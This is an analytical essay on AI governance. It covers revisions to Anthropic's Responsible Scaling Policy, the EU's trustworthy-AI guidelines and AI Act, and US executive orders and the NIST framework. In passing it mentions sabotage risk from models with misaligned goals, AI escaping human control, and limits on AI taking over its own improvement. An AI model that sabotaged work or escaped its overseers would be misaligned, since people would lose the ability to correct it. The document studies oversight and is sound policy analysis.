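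If a test showed warning signs and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic had to pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a better test, update the policy and continue. If the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic had to lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

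Anthropic's policy made almost no exceptions for competition. The company could move a model to a lower level if, for example, the world's defences against biological attack improved, but not because another company's model was equally dangerous. It envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then it would have to consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies, wrote that it was adopting its own "unilaterally", and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

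This commitment was far more complete than Google's or Microsoft's. Its weakness was that Anthropic's board could change any of it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company updated the public text first.

### The exception in version 2

The table compares version 1.0 with the last text of version 2 and the first text of version 3.

| Subject | 1.0 (September 2023) | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.0 (February 2026) |
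|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equally protective interim measures, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | No general duty to pause |
| Less careful competitors | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic promises only what it expects to achieve alone |
| Safeguards for later models | Define each level before training models at the level below | Describe them before training or deploying a model that needs them | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |
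| Theft of a model by a state | Must be expensive at ASL-3 | Targeted attacks outside ASL-3, but covered by ASL-4 | Strong protection is a recommendation to the industry |
| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | Summaries of risk and safeguard assessments at release | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Roadmap |

Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, after a year in which it had not fully followed version 1.0. Its page of policy updates lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most.

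Anthropic then relaxed several of the rules it had broken. It extended the three-month testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to rush. It dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet measure one with confidence, and it replaced its fixed tests with a duty to argue that each model was far enough from every threshold. These changes are defensible, since a promise to keep a buffer means little if nobody can measure it. But compliance with the new duty is harder to check, because it takes an expert to judge whether an argument is good enough, whereas anyone who knew the dates could see that a test was three days late.

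In a footnote to a clause about policy changes, Anthropic also wrote a much wider exception for competitors, which no longer required the other developer to be anything like a rogue state. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

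The executive summary of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers who skipped the footnotes would have thought the 2023 promise was unchanged.

The two smaller revisions of 2025 also gave Anthropic more flexibility. In version 2.1, it dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below, and promised to review its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In version 2.2, it no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against employees with direct access to model weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a biological attack was more likely to come from users who bypassed the safeguards on a public model. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change the same month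 it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

### Version 3: plans, recommendations and reports

Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limited Anthropic's own plans to what it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do. The company's more demanding promises became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic has published redlines, which mark every change to the wording, for several smaller revisions. For 3.0, its changelog has two sentences and a link instead of a redline, though a redline of a complete rewrite would probably have been hard to use.

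The split is clearest in security. The American research institute RAND grades how well a developer protects its model weights, and its Security Level 4 is meant to stop theft by states. Version 2.2 required similar protection, called the ASL-4 Security Standard, for models that dramatically accelerated AI research, and Anthropic expected to require it for models that helped states develop weapons. Version 3.0 only recommends this protection, though Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

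Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the first, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would cross the second, AI R&D-5, if it sped up AI development enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after the main training run. Two years of such growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

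Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold. Two weeks before issuing it, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which includes some of what that explanation would have covered. Anthropic now expects to make a strong case that such risks are under control, but does not promise to do so.

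The definition of a catastrophe changed too. Version 1.0 mentioned thousands of deaths, while the examples in version 3.0 are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The new definition is narrower, although the policy still covers help with ordinary chemical and biological weapons.

In return, Anthropic took on two new duties. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. They include finding unconventional ways to secure its models and keeping central records of all critical development work so that AI can search them for suspicious behaviour. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two, by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Neither goal seems very difficult,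 but Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report has to estimate the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic needs an outside reviewer only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an independent safety researcher would need. For now, "highly capable" means that the model has crossed the AI research threshold.

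Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust demand an external review and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic committed to disclosing the existence of every redaction, but it now has to show fully unredacted reports to only 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

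Anthropic also kept rewriting the AI research threshold. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The second test would not be met if AI did most of the work but the overall pace stayed the same, because Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably not accelerate out of control. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", which is a serious problem because most of the company's remaining promises to delay depend on that threshold.

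### One model under three versions

Suppose Anthropic finds during training that a new model could help a state's biologists design a novel weapon. The company can protect the model from criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service. A rival with equally weak security will release a similar model next month.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic has to pause training because the model is close to ASL-4 or beyond it. Training cannot resume until Anthropic has defined ASL-4 and secured the model accordingly. If the model is already past that level, the company must immediately secure the weights. The rival's release does not change these requirements, because an ordinary competitor rushing to release a model is not an extreme emergency.

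Under version 2.2, the scenario begins in much the same way. The model has reached a threshold for which Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, and Anthropic promised to describe those safeguards before training or deploying such a model. But the rival is about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic judges that this poses a serious risk to the world, it may wait, or it may lower its own requirements and release the model, provided that it publicly admits the danger and lobbies for regulation.

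Under version 3.0, Anthropic may continue, but it must extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise governments on detecting and responding to them. It must also discuss the model's risks publicly. If it relies heavily on the rival's carelessness to justify the release, the board and the Trust must agree. It does not need security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

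Without the rival, version 2.2 would require a pause because its exception would not apply, but version 3.0 probably would not require one. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. The promise covers only highly capable models, a term that for now depends on the AI research threshold, so it would not apply to a model that was very good at biology but ordinary at AI research.

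Anthropic justified version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy mainly by the behaviour of competitors, but version 2.2 already let it respond to a careless rival. The bigger change in version 3.0 is that Anthropic can cross some thresholds before its competitors do.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses and the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The company that paused also loses influence over other developers and the ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

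The argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI developers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this, though it could still be true. The argument is weakest when Anthropic is ahead, because continuing development then puts pressure on all the other developers.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also explained what had gone wrong with the thresholds. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness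 than in safety.

Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, meant to withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations, is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but the protection Anthropic moved to its recommendations is roughly Level 4. In version 2.2, Anthropic had written that its safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

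Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason for it. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means very costly safeguards or even a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare it, and the public then gets a misleading picture of the risk. Williams and Freund summarise his argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

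This is a real problem, and the struggle to rule out AI R&D-4 shows how much room there was for judgement. But any conditional promise that costs money to keep gives whoever made it a reason to deny that the condition has been met. The usual remedy is to let somebody else decide whether it has. Anthropic took a small step in that direction when it allowed the Trust to demand outside reviews, but by then it had already dropped its promise to pause.

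### A broken promise, and a mixed verdict

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so in a narrow sense it broke no commitment by doing so. Critics say its staff had given people a different impression. Mowshowitz collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained that the policy left unclear what would make Anthropic pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers.

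Hubinger said after the rewrite that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would leave them in place. His words can be read that way, but that reading makes the lines much less useful to anyone who relied on them. Mowshowitz argues that people did rely on them, since they saw the policy as a compromise in which Anthropic could keep building more powerful models because it had agreed on when to stop.

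Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should be held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between its policy and a release. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, admitted the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like", and defended the new promises because they let outsiders verify more.

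"Responsible scaling" has narrowed in meaning, because it no longer generally includes stopping. But Anthropic would still break version 3.0 of the policy if it weakened its ASL-3 protections, let seven months pass without a Risk Report or used a contract to prevent former employees from raising safety concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had never believed in the policy, therefore went too far when he said he had been right to call it empty.

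Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and point out that the exception in version 2 had already made every commitment conditional in principle. They also accept the argument about collective action. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then invoke the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the third, and value the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

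They still worry that, without the promise, releasing a dangerous model would damage Anthropic's reputation less, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable will not alarm governments the way a pause would. They say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact. They also worry about other companies, which modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding any new reports.

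Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability. This is a good reply to the argument about collective action, because a rival's carelessness may be a reason not to stop, but it does not prevent Anthropic from assigning a fixed number of people to security.

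### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It followed a September essay in which he called for AI development to slow down (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the sequel, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

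*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused pretraining because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next generation of models. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

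*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei also proposed legislation. Its main principles, listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include outside auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The proposal partly answers Williams and Freund, who had written that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation.

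The delay applies only to Anthropic's next model, so it may do little to slow AI development as a whole. Anthropic had argued in February that a pause by one company achieves little unless others join in.

A delay at one company can still be useful, because six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model, and giving up time in a close race makes the company's warnings easier to believe. Mowshowitz had predicted in April that Anthropic would go ahead with almost any model, and promised to admit the mistake if it ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. Six weeks is short for an extended pause, but it is evidence against his prediction.

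Anthropic's conduct here is close to what it promised in 2023. It found its safeguards inadequate for the next model and held back until it could improve them, with no exception for competitors. The halt to general releases resembles the old policy even more closely, because it is meant to end when a safeguard improves rather than on a fixed date.

The delay restores very little of the original commitment. Under version 1.0, outsiders knew at least roughly what would trigger a pause and what had to happen before training resumed. Amodei announced the delay after Anthropic had decided on it, and in the quoted passage he gave no test for whether alignment and security had become good enough. No one can check whether the old policy would have required a longer pause, because Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels.

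In the later texts of version 3, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. The delay shows that Anthropic took this seriously, but a company that considers a pause and decides against it has still kept its word. Anthropic could have begun pretraining in November without breaking version 3.4, unless one of its promises about competitors applied. It could also begin in January without having reached the higher standard.

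## Trustworthy AI in government policy

Anthropic could rewrite its own scaling policy, but once a government writes a safety name into law, changing the duties attached to it takes a vote of the legislature. Governments have used the name "trustworthy" most. The European Union chose it in 2019 for voluntary guidelines, then wrote it into the first article of the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. In the United States, Donald Trump put the word in the title of an executive order in 2020, and Joe Biden did the same in 2023.

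### Lawful, ethical and robust

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. They published their guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 public comments on a first draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is included because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well.

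The experts started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

Each requirement came with a list of questions for developers to ask themselves. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) that the group worried companies could turn voluntary guidelines into "an empty PR-exercise" and hoped practical questions would make this harder.

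The questions were more specific than most lists of principles, but a company could answer all of them badly and still call its product trustworthy. Nobody had the authority to reject that claim, and the company faced no penalty for making it.

The name also had a commercial purpose. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who belonged to the group, said that Europe had already lost parts of the technological race to the United States and China. If people couldn't trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, trustworthiness could become Europe's selling point. Metzinger thought this basic idea was exactly right, but he objected to what the group had done with it.

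### The dispute over red lines

In an April 2019 newspaper article, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best text in the world on the subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces part of the article.

*No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, gives Metzinger's account of the drafting. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list that included scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, AI that operates in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines". The final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and refers to "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

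Other people support parts of this account. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, but in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she praised the result as a breakthrough by a very diverse group. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he was hardly neutral because he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt.

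Of the 52 members, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 from companies or their lobbying associations, four ethics experts, and ten from consumer protection and civil rights organisations.

Smuha replies that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the rest. Any member, including Metzinger, could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. She also points out that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and that an expert group has no power to write binding ones.

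Consensus is only a partial defence, because it stops one side from inserting text that others reject but also lets one side block text that others want, and Metzinger's complaint was about a deletion. The group's rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but half the members were from industry, so Metzinger could not have counted on winning one.

Smuha argues more convincingly that the guidelines kept the idea of a red line without the phrase. They class certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so nobody may trade them off against other goals. Where no acceptable trade-off exists, development and use of a system "should not proceed in that form". This is close to a red line, but "in that form" leaves the developer free to try another form, and the rule doesn't name any particular use of AI.

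Industry was not responsible for every deletion. The group also reduced a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control, to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Smuha also recalls that disagreement over general AI often did not divide industry from everyone else.

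The proposed red lines met different fates once the EU began to legislate.

| Proposed red line | In the 2019 guidelines | In the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | The weapons are a "critical concern" | Outside the Act, which does not cover military uses |
| Scoring citizens | A critical concern | Banned if it leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
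| Identifying people by their faces | A critical concern | Police may not do it live in public places, with listed exceptions; most other remote identification is high-risk |
| AI in disguise | A critical concern | Allowed, but people must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |

Metzinger accused governments as well as companies of "ethics washing" to delay regulation. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines, which is evidence against his accusation. In June 2019 the same experts had also asked the Commission to consider binding rules on traceability, audits and oversight. But the Act's main duties will not apply until December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines.

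### Can a tool be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected to the name. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that robust, reliable AI would make a dishonest government more effective at behaving badly.

The objection rests on a distinction between trusting and relying. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was supposedly so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by it. If Kant had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. For Baier, trust involves depending on someone's goodwill, which is why it can be betrayed. A bridge has no goodwill, so people who feel betrayed when one collapses blame the engineer, the inspector or the city.

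The experts responded to this objection in their final text by explaining that "trustworthy" applies to the whole arrangement in which people use a system, including those who build and run it. This answers the objection in principle, but it also makes the name much harder to justify, because testing software can't establish whether a police force will use it honestly.

People call ropes and brakes trustworthy without confusing anyone, but they mean only that the rope will hold or the brake will work. If governments meant only this about AI, they could write "reliable", which is a weaker claim and easier to test. "Trustworthy" also carries the approval that people give to honest people, much as Stevenson's persuasive definition of "culture" kept the word's praise while changing what it described.

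A year later, Metzinger was less critical. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020), he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed the Commission's plans for a law. They repeated that calling a technology trustworthy raises fundamental problems, but considered the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

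*How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) offers a political explanation for the vagueness. It uses the philosopher Ernesto Laclau's term "empty signifier", which means a word that a coalition leaves open so that people who disagree can unite behind it. "Sustainability", for example, unites those who want greener growth with those who want less growth. In this reading, lawyers, ethicists and companies could each find their own aims in "trustworthy AI", but companies had more power. The guidelines discuss conflicts between ethical principles but not between ethics and profit, and their questions for assessing a system are addressed to the managers of the company that makes it.

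The point about profit is good. When Amazon's experimental software for screening job applications was found to disadvantage women, fairness conflicted with cheap recruitment rather than with another ethical principle. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Stamboliev and Christiaens treat "robust" as the companies' part of the definition, although passengers have at least as much interest in robust brakes as the manufacturer does. They also write that the guidelines assume there will be more AI and rule out asking whether to pursue a project at all, which is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' sentence about systems that should not proceed.

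### Human oversight, from guideline to Article 14

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure that some others are AI, and places almost no requirements on the rest. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because people use it in one of eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

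Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had warned against this approach in 2020. They thought the distinction between high and low risk was too crude, because uses move from one field to another and risks change over time. Anything not clearly labeled high-risk could enter the market unchecked.

The requirement of human oversight shows what the guidelines gained and lost as they became law. In 2019 it applied to every AI system. The experts described three forms of oversight. In the first, a person can intervene in every decision, which the experts thought was often impossible or undesirable. In the second, a person monitors the system as it runs. In the third, a person is "in command", watching the system's wider social and economic effects and deciding whether and when to use it. The less oversight people could exercise, the more testing the system needed.

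Article 14 of the Act turns this into a duty on providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police database, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

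Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants. Under the guidelines, the chain should consider whether to use such software at all, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. Under the Act, the developer will break the law if recruiters can't override the ranking, and so will the supermarket if it puts an untrained intern in charge of overseeing the software. Either could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

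A recruiter who has the training and authority to overrule the system but accepts every ranking for a year is a harder case. The Act requires that people be able to overrule the system, but it sets no test of whether they ever do. Someone with one afternoon to review 400 applications will probably accept the system's rankings, though a court might decide that oversight under such conditions is not effective.

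Most AI systems, such as an app that recommends music or a chatbot that helps with homework, fall under no duty of human oversight. The Act only encourages their developers to adopt voluntary codes based on the 2019 guidelines. A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though people use it in a sensitive area, for instance because it does only a narrow clerical task, but it must document that judgement. The Act largely dropped the broadest form of oversight, "in command", although it requires public bodies and some private ones to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

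The meaning of "trustworthy" narrowed as it became law. The term covered far fewer systems and somewhat fewer duties, but for the first time someone could be penalized for breaching one of those duties.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, argued in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023) that the EU's draft AI Act confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and in AI used by governments, they concluded that the EU had a simplistic idea of trust and was overstating what its law could do. They also warned that people might trust a system more, or less, than it deserved.

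The text of the final Act partly supports them. Its stated purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". The provider makes this judgement first, and for most of the sensitive areas no outside body has to confirm it before the system goes on sale.

An AI system can pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy, and vice versa. A spam filter that loses one in five genuine messages poses little risk to health or rights, so the Act does not regulate it, but nobody would call it trustworthy. A well-tested system that helps surgeons plan operations may deserve much trust and still be high-risk.

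Whether people have reason to trust a government's use of AI also depends on how officials handle its errors. For example, two cities might use the same system to flag possible fraud in housing benefit claims, and in both it flags 2 honest claimants in every 100. In the first city, an official phones each person flagged and corrects mistakes within a week. In the second, payments stop at once and letters of complaint go unanswered. Only the first city gives claimants a reason for trust, although the error rate is the same in both.

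However, this example also counts against a strong version of the criticism, because the Act does regulate the second city. The city must have a competent person oversee the system, assess its effect on claimants' rights beforehand, tell claimants that the system helps make decisions about them, and explain its role if they ask. These duties cover some of the conduct that makes an institution worth trusting. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt are right that low enough risk does not make AI trustworthy, but the mistake is mainly in the name. The individual duties make good sense as rules about risk and accountability. The EU could have called its aim "AI with acceptable risks" and changed hardly any articles, although the law would have been harder to promote.

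### The delays of 2026

The high-risk rules for the eight sensitive areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That July the EU adopted an amending law, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the amendments took effect, six days before the original deadline.

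Article 14 therefore binds nobody yet. The supermarket in the example could buy its ranking software today, with no way to override it, and would not breach any oversight duty under the Act. The delay will also have a lasting effect. It gives developers sixteen more months to put high-risk systems on the market before the rules apply, and the Act mostly exempts those systems unless their design later changes significantly.

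The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The reason is fair, because without a standard a small company would have to guess what "effectively overseen" means for its software and risk a large fine.

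The amendments changed some duties as well as dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the aim of trustworthy AI and includes a commitment not to reduce the level of protection. But companies that once had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently must now take measures to "support the development" of that understanding. This gives a firm a much better defence than before if it offers an optional course and no staff attend.

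The regulation also narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Lift software that detects a hand in the door would qualify, unlike software that only shortens waiting times.

Industrial machinery is no longer subject to the Act's full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery, and these should apply by August 2028. If it does so on time, the protection will have moved to that law.

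The law became stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because their makers took no reasonable precautions. The EU thus added a prohibition to its version of "trustworthy" AI, whereas Google had removed the list of refusals from its version of "responsible" AI in 2025.

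Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only gained time. Her objection is the opposite of Metzinger's, since she believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted real cuts. She is right that most of those demands remain on paper, but the changes will matter to someone whom unsupervised software rejects for a job in 2027.

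### "Trustworthy" in American executive orders

The American government has mostly used "trustworthy" in executive orders, which a president can issue alone and a successor can quickly revoke. Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13960, on 3 December 2020. It set nine principles for AI used by federal agencies, including that it should be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. Agencies had to list their uses of AI every year and bring each one into line with the principles or retire it. The order did not cover defence, national security or private companies' own use of AI.

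Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, called for the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, and it applied to private developers too. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had passed at the time, had to report to the government on the model's security and safety test results. The order also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, immigration and competition. "Trustworthy" had come to cover much more than it did three years earlier, though the reporting requirement itself was specific.

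Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he issued a new order in favour of American dominance in AI and systems "free from ideological bias". He left his own 2020 order in force and built on it in July 2025 with another, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies already had to check whether a model was accurate and secure under the 2020 order's principles, and now they also have to check whether it favours a political doctrine. This is much harder to measure and easier for officials to decide as they please.

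### NIST's framework and its partners' instructions

The most detailed American account of trustworthy AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that also looks after weights and measures. Congress asked for it, and NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. According to the framework, trustworthy AI is:

- valid and reliable
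- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Much of this matches the European list. The main omissions are human oversight and the wellbeing of society and the environment, although the framework mentions both elsewhere. NIST describes trustworthiness as a spectrum and says it is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. This is better than a simple line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, because a system's accuracy should not make up for leaking everyone's medical records.

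The framework then sets out four kinds of work for organisations. They govern by deciding who is responsible, map the setting in which people will use the system and what could go wrong, measure the risks, and manage them. A company with hiring software might compare how often the software recommends men and women with similar qualifications, set a limit for the difference, and withdraw the software if the difference exceeds that limit. But the company chooses the limit. The framework is voluntary, and NIST explicitly does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so a company could follow every step and still decide that a large difference is tolerable.

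In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the outside researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. In an earlier version of their agreement, NIST had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. In the new version, it left out all three and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on tracing the origin of digital content and labelling AI output.

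The new wording also changed the research priorities. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and correct models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. The new one kept the word "bias" but used it to mean political slant. Finding that a model rated the same loan application lower when the applicant had a foreign name would have been priority work under the old agreement, but it is doubtful whether it would count under the new one. The instructions bound only NIST's partners, though, and did not stop anyone from studying fairness elsewhere.

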